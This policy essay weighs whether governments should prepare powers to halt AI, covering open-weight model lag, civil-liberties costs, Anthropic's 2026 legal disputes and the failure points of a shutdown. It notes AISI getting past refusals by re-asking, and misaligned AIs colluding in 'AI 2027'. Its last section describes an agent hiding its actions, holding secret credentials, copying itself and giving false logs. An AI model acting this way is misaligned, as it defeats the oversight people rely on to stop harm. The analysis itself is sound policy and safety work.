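Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the score of the leading open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates based on Epoch's own index of general ability. Mozilla measured the gap using the length of the tasks that models can complete.

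Two more measurements concern hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index of hacking skills that Epoch AI built.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
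| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

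"Not years" is clearly right. "At most a few months" fits general ability but understates the gap in hacking, one of the two kinds of misuse the essay is about. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8–10 months on those with private questions and 4–6 months on those with public ones. The larger figure may be closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

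It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. It seems to be closing in hacking, since AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

All these measurements also count the lag from the date the public could first use a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Public release is the right starting point for someone worried about criminals. But the danger from what an AI might do inside the company that built it begins earlier, so for someone worried about that, the lead over open-weight developers is longer than the table suggests.

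Suppose a government halted only the companies with closed models for a year, while open-weight developers kept improving at their usual rate. They would catch up after about three months on Raschka's figures, or after six or seven in hacking on Barry's, and then lead for the rest of the year. They might slow down without better models to learn from, but such a halt would still gain months at most. Cutting everyone's computing power, as in the soft pause, avoids this problem because it also stops open-weight developers from training, but it wouldn't affect copies of models that people have already downloaded.

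Those copies can be cheap to run and have weak safeguards. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. An attack on a simulated network cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older closed models that performed about as well.

AISI sees the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor want to use the time the same way. A six-month lag gives hospitals and power companies twice as long to do so as a three-month lag.

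### What changes if nobody uses the power

Most of the drawbacks described in the May essay come from keeping a restriction in force. If a regulator has the power to stop a release in an emergency but normally doesn't use it, the public still gets the model. There is also no need to police leaks year after year if the aim is to stop dangerous work in a crisis rather than to keep AI scarce.

The argument from brittleness is also much weaker against a halt held in reserve, because it is about societies that rely on nonproliferation as their main defence. The halt can fail without weakening other defences such as better software or stricter controls on dangerous materials. Hardware like the soft pause's is an exception because it can fail on an ordinary day.

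The lack of a bottleneck weakens an enforcement power about equally whether it is in use or held in reserve. As better algorithms let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, controlling chips will achieve less. A government could pay the same amount each year to maintain a capacity that steadily loses value.

Market concentration is a problem from the first day, because developers would have to comply with the standing requirements. Suppose tests, audits and the ability to shut down models on command cost any developer $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Legislators would probably exempt small companies, but exempting a large developer of open-weight models would be harder. A company can't promise to switch off a model that strangers have downloaded, so a duty to keep every model switchable would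 in effect ban open release, even if no emergency ever came.

The AI Futures Project gives a partial answer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group denies wanting to ban open-source AI while leaving the big companies alone. It says most attempts to regulate AI safety have exempted open-source projects, and real proposals mainly concern large companies or treaties between states. Such rules would hold back the leaders, which should make the market less concentrated. This answer works as long as corporate AI becomes dangerous "long before" open-source AI, as the group expected in 2025. With a lag of three to seven months, the exemption wouldn't stay safe for long. MIRI wants limits on open release and doesn't offer the exemption.

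The office that would hold the power is also a problem, because its staff would have to watch for the trigger, and their budget and careers would depend on other people taking the threat seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a permanent expansion of government powers, and a standing office is a likely way for that to happen. After ten quiet years, its director might propose to justify the budget by monitoring smaller models or some other technology. Or the office may decay from disuse, as the neglected US plan for cyber incidents did. Both outcomes are bad for an optimist, who would be paying for an agency that either keeps growing or wouldn't work.

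A prepared law can, however, satisfy the demand for clear limits. Narayanan and Kapoor want advocates to state how far they would go, and a statute would do this by listing the permitted orders and the evidence each one requires. But the list would need regular revision, and each revision would be a chance to lengthen it.

### Resilience as the rival use of the same effort

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into resilience. In cybersecurity, they want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. In biology, they point out that an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make an attack harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They can also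 ask trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting an attack with AI's help. Most of these measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the history of computer security supports them. When worms began to spread across the internet, engineers improved browsers and operating systems and companies got better at fixing flaws, but nobody restricted access to computers. Programs called fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding software many unusual inputs, have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, in part because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take major shopping and search sites offline. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

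The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published repair to locate the flaw, so defenders who work quickly can still lose if the update takes too long to reach users. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, observed that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

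Building an enforcement capacity might draw attention away from this work. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that nonproliferation does this to sturdier defences. Attention is probably scarcer than money, since few officials understand AI and a legislature can pass only so many bills about it. In May they noted that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, where optimists and pessimists agree.

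They explain this well. Resilience needs money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and action by thousands of local bodies. A restriction on AI companies needs only a decision by the executive branch, and it feels morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. An off switch is tempting for the same reasons. A politician who had voted for one could claim that the government had dealt with AI, even if the local hospital still ran software full of security holes. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but the possibility is a more serious drawback than the expense.

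Only part of the enforcement capacity competes with resilience. Chip registers, data centre inspections and self-limiting hardware take effort away from resilience and contribute little to it, but model tests, incident reports and expert officials serve both purposes equally well.

Resilience also can't replace enforcement against every danger. The AI Futures Project argues that there is no defence if the AI systems on both sides are misaligned. In the worst branch of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to protect them from each other, and the two AIs make a deal. Resilience measures such as better hospital software wouldn't help much in that case. An optimist can answer that this scenario is very unlikely, but the disagreement is then about how likely the danger is rather than how best to prepare for it.

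Narayanan and Kapoor's latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), leaves slightly more room for a reserve power. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, but they also favour a "broad portfolio of defenses" and accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They don't propose a way to slow it, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

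### Preparing for a danger that may be distant

If an AI emergency is decades away, a government could reasonably wait before building enforcement capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to this position in their original essay. They wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They saw no need to look beyond the period in which AI is a normal technology.

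The AI Futures Project answered them in 2025, well before the exchange with Thompson. The group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, but it also argued from its opponents' assumptions, which it guessed meant a delay of roughly 50 to 100 years. Even with that delay, it said, people should take sensible steps now to prevent a disaster that their children might face. It cited the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance, unaffordable housing and the neglect of nuclear power as problems that earlier generations could have dealt with more easily.

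These examples fit some parts of an enforcement capacity better than others. Delay makes chips and released models harder to control, much as it makes housing harder to afford. It matters less for emergency powers, because Congress could write roughly the same ones in 2040 as today. If the danger were 50 years away, a capacity costing $2 billion a year would cost $100 billion before anyone needed it, and its hardware would have become obsolete many times over. On a long timeline, the case is strongest for inexpensive measures that stay usable for decades.

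The group also defends acting without proof, which bears on the first of the three marks. In early March 2020, some people saw how fast the new coronavirus was spreading and expected a pandemic. Others replied that this prediction rested on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor treat speculative AI risks the way those skeptics treated the virus. It says great uncertainty is no reason to act as if we were certain of being safe. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution, but they say it needs a stronger justification. A stockpile of masks needs much less justification than an order to stay at home, and most of an enforcement capacity is closer to the stockpile.

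The AI Futures Project's best argument concerns Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that policymakers should be ready to change course. Its example is a government that wants to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack, which would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Similarly, spreading powerful AI as widely as possible makes a later restriction harder to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a world with many models would be less likely to need such a restriction, but they can't easily recommend both spreading AI as widely as possible and keeping a real ability to reverse that spread.

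The argument about distance has weakened since then, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor now take self-improving AI more seriously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. STABL plans to measure progress towards that point to give early warning, and its founders find the first results reassuring. AI agents do well on research tasks whose answers a computer can check, but expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers they produced for open-ended tasks.

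If a warning did come, governments would need the plan for changing course that Narayanan and Kapoor haven't yet provided.

Other sceptics have gone further. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel expected them to argue, but they agreed that the difference didn't matter very much and that the world needs a plan that makes sense at either probability. Someone who sees a 20% chance within about two years isn't an optimist of Narayanan and Kapoor's kind, but the debate shows that a person can expect most of the change to come slowly and still want to prepare for it to come quickly.

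### If governments will act anyway

Some advocates argue that a country that has not prepared powers in advance will improvise them in an emergency, and that the improvised powers will probably be worse than anything a legislature would have designed.

The United States provided an example in June 2026. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday as the most powerful model in the world, and by Friday it was offline. The Commerce Department had restricted foreign access in a private letter, so even Canadians lost access. The apparent reasons were concern about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The interruption was temporary, and by December a later version, Fable 5.2, led Raschka's ranking of public models.

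The episode has most of what Narayanan and Kapoor object to. Officials acted because they feared a harm, the restriction fell on people who had done nothing wrong, and the government made the decision in a private letter. A law that stated its trigger and required a public order would at least have made the decision less secretive.

But the Commerce Department used an existing power, export controls, on a chatbot. A later government might likewise stretch a purpose-built AI power beyond its intended use. A new law also wouldn't remove the temptation to use export controls unless Congress made that law the only permitted route. So the episode supports a well-drafted law that replaces looser powers, but counts against one that only adds to them.

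Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect improvisation if resilience fails. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be "forced to take extraordinary actions" that are more onerous and less effective. They also describe the government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Together, these statements imply that extraordinary action is fairly likely. Anyone who believes that and wants to limit the damage to liberty has a reason to write limits on such action now.

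Proponents of the normal-technology view could object that preparing an enforcement power makes its use more likely, because a ready-made power is easier to use. Officials who have one may also feel less pressure to do the slower work of building resilience. Proponents could add that a government too slow and rigid to protect its hospitals would probably also mismanage an off switch.

Both objections are much stronger against a worldwide system of licensed chips than against a short statute allowing a narrow, temporary order after a demonstrated loss of control. The chip system would need years of competent management and would compete with resilience work for the few officials who understand the subject. The statute would need much less management and much less of those officials' time. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning therefore gives an optimist a reason to write the statute, but not to put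 a switch in every chip.

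## The civil-liberties objection and the safeguards offered in reply

The case for a short statute over a switch in every chip is stronger when harm to civil liberties is counted. Infrastructure for controlling AI can do four kinds of harm even if nobody ever orders a halt. Officials watch people who have done nothing wrong. Attackers can try to use the shutdown mechanism themselves. Researchers may avoid lawful work that could get them into trouble. Every later government inherits the apparatus, including governments that its designers would never have trusted with it.

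A strict trigger may restrain a later government, but it doesn't prevent surveillance, hacking or self-censorship, which can all happen before anyone claims the trigger has been met.

### Watching people who have done nothing wrong

A register of large data centres intrudes on very few people, since hardly anyone owns such a centre. A strict version of the capacity could intrude on many more. MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes measures such as monitoring AI researchers' computers to check that the researchers follow research guidelines, limiting sales of personal computers and gaming graphics cards, and perhaps monitoring some of that hardware. To stop a rogue AI from spreading, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance marketplaces such as Upwork strictly check customers' identities or require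 proof that they are human. Every customer would have to pass these checks, which would work best if they started before the emergency, because an AI could open accounts well in advance.

MIRI's researchers offer these as possible measures and don't claim that every halt needs all of them. They hope to exempt home computers, but they say the exemption might not last if advanced models had already spread widely or if better algorithms had made dangerous AI possible on very little hardware. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an optimist can reasonably doubt that the exemption would hold.

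The proposal's advocates acknowledge that it would greatly expand international authority over AI development. They reply that AI could itself bring unprecedented surveillance and entrench an authoritarian government, and that limited oversight now might spare people harsher controls later. Someone who expects AI to stay under ordinary control has little reason to accept the oversight on those grounds.

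In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complains that Congress has left the limits on military surveillance of Americans to closed-door bargaining between officials and an AI company. EFF was writing about a contract dispute, but the same complaint would apply to a chip register that officials ran under private agreements with manufacturers. A statute could at least limit who may see the records, for what purpose and for how long.

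Buterin answers the objection by exempting consumer machines. This protects nearly everybody's privacy at home but leaves the scheme covering less hardware, and he estimates that laptops will match today's supercomputers in about five years. The scheme would then stop working unless governments extended it to laptops. Anyone who accepts it because it covers only industrial hardware should therefore want the law to end it on a fixed date.

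Officials can also use checks that reveal little. An inspector can count chips without seeing what they are computing. Measurements from outside a data centre, perhaps of its electricity use, might show whether it is training a model, without exposing customers' data. MIRI's researchers also suggest AI auditors that could catch prohibited work while preserving privacy, but they rated that technology's readiness low. Limiting what officials see also makes enforcement less selective. If they know only that a data centre is training something, they can't tell a banned model from a weather model, and have to stop both or neither.

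### A switch that attackers could use

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, published its objection in 2025, while it faced opposing pressures from the American and Chinese governments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes the American pressure, which included a bill that would require tracking in chips and left room for remote kill switches. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips already contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*.

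The company's security chief, David Reber Jr., answered both in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He said they would put at risk the medical scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic-management systems and self-driving cars that use Nvidia's processors.

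Nvidia had a commercial reason to argue this, because it wanted to sell chips in China. Part of the statement concerns *secret* backdoors, and nothing about the soft pause would be secret. A rule that covered only industrial AI hardware would exempt most medical scanners, but not the data centres on which hospitals increasingly rely. But Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies even to a publicly known mechanism, because an attacker could still break it.

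His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while still letting investigators listen in. The government planned to split the key to each chip between two federal agencies, so that neither could listen alone. This reassured few people, since both agencies answered to the same president. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access, so a determined criminal could avoid surveillance that law-abiding customers would still be exposed to.

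Buterin would divide control among international bodies, at least one of them non-military, which is an improvement on dividing it between two agencies of one government. How much this protects against attackers depends on how many keys a stop order needs. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any particular key. With only one key, the yearly risk that the thief could stop the chips is 1%. If a stop order needs three keys out of five and the thefts are independent, the risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. The actual risk would be higher, because the key holders would probably use similar software with similar flaws.

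This makes a shutdown slower, since three officials in different countries have to agree before anything stops. In the soft pause, a single missing signature stops the chips. That makes it much harder to evade, because anyone who wanted to keep AI running through a pause would need all three keys, but also much easier to sabotage, because blocking one key is enough.

### Research and publication

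US controls on encryption also restricted something people can write down. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption software with munitions, and exporters needed a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The programmer was Phil Zimmermann, and the investigation ended in 1996 without charges. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, making the point that an export control on software could also be a control on speech.

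Court rulings and executive action eventually ended most of the restrictions. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued with EFF's help. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that source code was protected speech, and early the next year the Clinton administration relaxed most of the export rules. By then businesses had also come to oppose the restrictions, because online shops and banks needed encryption. So a democracy can dismantle controls on a technology, but in this case it took most of a decade and the support of a powerful industry.

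A ban on dangerous algorithmic research could affect people today even if it applied only during a halt. A student choosing a subject for a five-year doctorate would have to consider whether the research might become illegal halfway through. People would avoid more lawful research if the definition of dangerous research were vaguer.

It is unclear how far American free-speech law would protect a developer's limits on how its model is used. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) argued in a court brief that a developer's choices about what its model will and won't do are expression. EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the brief. The judge ruled for Anthropic, which the brief supported, but EFF notes that she left open whether choices about how customers may use a technology are protected speech in their own right.

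The usual safeguard is court review. American courts used film censorship cases to work out rules for officials who license speech. The censor has to decide quickly, a judge has to be able to review the decision promptly, and the government carries the burden of proof. Applied to AI research, these rules would protect most papers, but they would also slow the government down when it was right to block one, and nobody could recall a paper that went online during the review.

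The law could instead exclude publication from the enforcement capacity and control only large amounts of compute. Whether that would be enough depends on how long the halt has to last.

### Pauses that outlast their reason

In September 2023, Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) wrote *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* for the same Effective Altruism Forum debate as Larsen's proposal. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

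His best example is German nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months. The suspension became part of a plan to close every German plant. He also mentions the United States, where building a nuclear plant has stayed legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

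Matthew Barnett gives several reasons why a pause on AI might also be hard to end. If the law requires proof that a system is safe before work resumes, nobody may ever be able to supply it, because the main fear is of an AI that hides its intentions. Chips and ideas would also accumulate during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, and a cautious government would hesitate to allow that. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, could join the campaign to keep the pause.

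He admits that some moratoriums were short, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on risky virus experiments. His examples don't establish how often a pause becomes permanent, and his range of 10–50% is a judgement. But the DNA moratorium ended after scientists had agreed on rules for doing the work safely, so the people who stopped knew roughly what would let them start again. Advocates of dormant capacity discuss at length what would trigger a halt, but they also need to state what would end one.

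An expiry date is the obvious safeguard. A halt could lapse after 60 days, for instance, unless the legislature voted to renew it. Anyone who wanted to make the halt permanent would then have to defend that in public, though legislators might still decide unwisely, as they did in Germany when they voted for the phase-out. The drawback is that developers would know how long they had to wait. Larsen feared that companies would spend a short pause stockpiling chips, and a published end date would help them plan. Buterin intends his pause to last one or two years, but the three-signature rule sets no end date, so one body could keep the chips off for as long as it refused to sign.

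The longer a halt lasts, the more surveillance it needs. Matthew Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by half about every nine months. If AI in general improved that fast, better algorithms would offset a 90% cut in compute in about two and a half years. A pause of one or two years could therefore slow AI down even if researchers remained free to publish, but a halt lasting decades would have to restrict publication, and Barnett thinks it might eventually require a "global police state". He would accept even that if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence was anywhere near strong enough.

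### The export-control order of 12 June 2026

The US government used two existing powers against Anthropic in 2026. Neither was designed to shut down AI, so these uses give some idea of how officials behave when the law doesn't define what counts as an emergency.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from providing Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate American from foreign users at scale, so it switched off both models for everyone, taking Fable 5 offline three days after its release.

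The government did give reasons. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials also told Anthropic they believed someone had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, though he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns beforehand (S&P Global, 2026). Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing a way around a safeguard would help people use it.

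Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the flaws the technique had exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Outsiders could not judge who was right. The Commerce Department didn't publish the order, and Kessler said no other department had to review it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the department often sends such private letters about chip exports to China but had never sent one so broad. Experts cited by Reuters doubted that the law covered the case, since people mostly use these models remotely and nobody exports them. The Harvard Law Review blog also called export-control rules a strained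 fit, and noted that in 2025 the same administration had withdrawn a rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item.

The order was not triggered by any published condition, so there was none that could end it. Anthropic negotiated for about two and a half weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that nobody could easily tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. When the trigger is published, the public can check which motive was behind an order.

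Kessler's testimony also shows how a power can influence companies without being used. A congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate with the government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finalised the framework in August and declined to publish it. Developers therefore have to guess what will keep them out of trouble, and the safest course is to do whatever officials ask.

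A dormant statute could produce the same quiet pressure. It would produce less if it listed the only grounds for an order, because an official can't credibly threaten what the law plainly forbids. But the power then wouldn't cover a danger nobody had thought to list. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off on the day it lost its models, when it said the government *should* be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

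### The supply-chain designations

Anthropic's other dispute began with a contract under which the military could use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses, and on 26 February it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems, and officials then ordered its removal within 180 days.

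Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's reasons. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's weights and guardrails. He added that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch. Michael's worry is still reasonable, because no commander wants to depend on software that its maker might disable mid-operation.

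The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down. In the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), she found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing before they acted. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But it had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported.

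On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that a company could manipulate its product for noble reasons and still be a risk, and that the need for speed justified giving Anthropic a hearing after the designation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the verb alongside others such as "sabotage" and thought it covered only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

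The law in this dispute stated a condition, but officials stretched it to cover a quarrel over contract terms. They could do the same with an AI statute that allowed a halt whenever a system posed "an unacceptable risk". A condition such as "the system copied itself to outside computers without permission" is harder to stretch, though it also misses more dangers. In its brief, FIRE warned that the designation would signal to other businesses that the government would punish those who disagreed with it. Judge Henderson made much the same point about the replacement supplier, and it also applies to a shutdown power. A developer that had seen a rival shut down after arguing with the government would probably avoid such arguments itself.

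Court review helped Anthropic quickly in one case and not at all in the other. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her on 26 March, about three weeks after Hegseth's determination and five months before she struck it down. But the appeals court didn't rule on the other designation until late September, after the 180 days for removing Claude had run out. A small company might not have survived that long. A statute could let officials act first and make the order lapse unless a court confirmed it within, say, seven days. The halt would start just as quickly, but a judge would have only a week to rule on secret and highly technical evidence, and might approve the order without proper scrutiny or free a dangerous system.

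These cases also affect the insurance calculation, which started by assuming a 1% chance of wrongful use over ten years. Officials used existing powers against the same AI company twice in about four months, and a court found one designation illegal. Neither action stopped the whole industry, so the harm was far below the $2 trillion in the example. But an optimist could now put the chance of wrongful use at 20% without being paranoid, and the capacity would then be worth buying only for someone who puts the danger above about 5%.

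### The right to compute

Some state legislators want to protect computing before anyone tries to restrict it. Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Officials also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. This resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to laws limiting free speech.

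Montana's original bill would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to be able to disable the AI and return control to humans within a reasonable time. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The enacted law requires only that the operator write a risk management policy after deploying the system, and it doesn't require a shutdown plan. This counts against MIRI's claim that the ability to stop a dangerous technology seems uncontroversial, since a legislature declined to require that ability even for a single AI running a power plant.

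The law binds only Montana's state and local governments, and federal law overrides it, so it would not stop Congress from building an enforcement capacity. The idea has also spread slowly. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reported that Idaho's version failed in committee, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that New Hampshire's did not become law.

A federal statute would still do well to borrow Montana's test. An order stopping one company's training after its AI had attacked other people's computers could probably pass, but a permanent limit on gaming cards, imposed because somebody might one day train a dangerous model at home, almost certainly could not. The drawback for pessimists is that the government would carry a heavy burden of proof, so an AI would keep running when the evidence about its danger was ambiguous. Anthropic's biology tests,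 for example, left the company unable to show that its models were either safe or dangerous.

### Would a government give up its own AI?

Buterin's design allows no military exemption, because the same signatures keep every machine running. This is a strong protection against abuse, since a president who shut down AI to silence critics or entrench his party would also shut down the army's AI. Leaders would therefore hesitate to order a halt, and some would probably wait too long in a real emergency.

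It may also keep governments from joining. The Pentagon excluded Claude partly because an American company might one day stop it from working. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the appeals court's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" this. The Pentagon would hardly install chips that any one of three international bodies could turn off. China, which questioned Nvidia over a suspected backdoor, would probably refuse too.

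An exemption would make an agreement much easier to reach. But the halt would then not apply to the users Buterin thinks are most likely to cause a disaster. A government could also switch off everyone else's AI and keep its own, which a civil libertarian would probably consider worse than having no switch.

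## Whether the capacity would work when called on

A government could settle all of this, build the capacity, and then find that it doesn't work. In the insurance example, the capacity was worth having only if it averted more than 2% of the loss.

The most detailed study of how a shutdown might fail comes from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (28 October 2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude that if the US government decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped control and its electricity had to be cut, neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. MIRI's researchers found in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that the technology is ready, but many of the obstacles that Colgan and colleagues describe are legal or organisational.

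### Why officials couldn't just pull the plug

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise. Any of the six can fail:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, notices that something is wrong. This fails if the AI hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or a cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and cancels its credentials. This fails if the AI holds accounts that no human knows about.
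3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building. This fails if the operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time.
5. The government forces network companies to cut the building off from the internet. It would have to reach many private companies, and one missed connection could defeat the attempt. The legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both.
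6. A utility or grid operator cuts the electricity. This fails if the building has backup power or the AI can use computers abroad.

The first two steps already look unreliable. Agents in tests have shown signs of being able to evade monitoring, and they have acquired and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

A cooperative developer can stop a model quickly, as Anthropic did in June, but Anthropic controlled the software and was willing to obey. Colgan and colleagues worry about cases where the developer won't act or can't, where the AI has turned the developer's own monitoring against the developer, or where people can't agree fast enough that they have lost control. These failures could easily happen together, because a capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge.

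The example is deliberately moderate, because officials facing the end of civilisation might ignore the law. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented space at a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it passes off as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

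Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including backup power, the difficulty of finding the hardware, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

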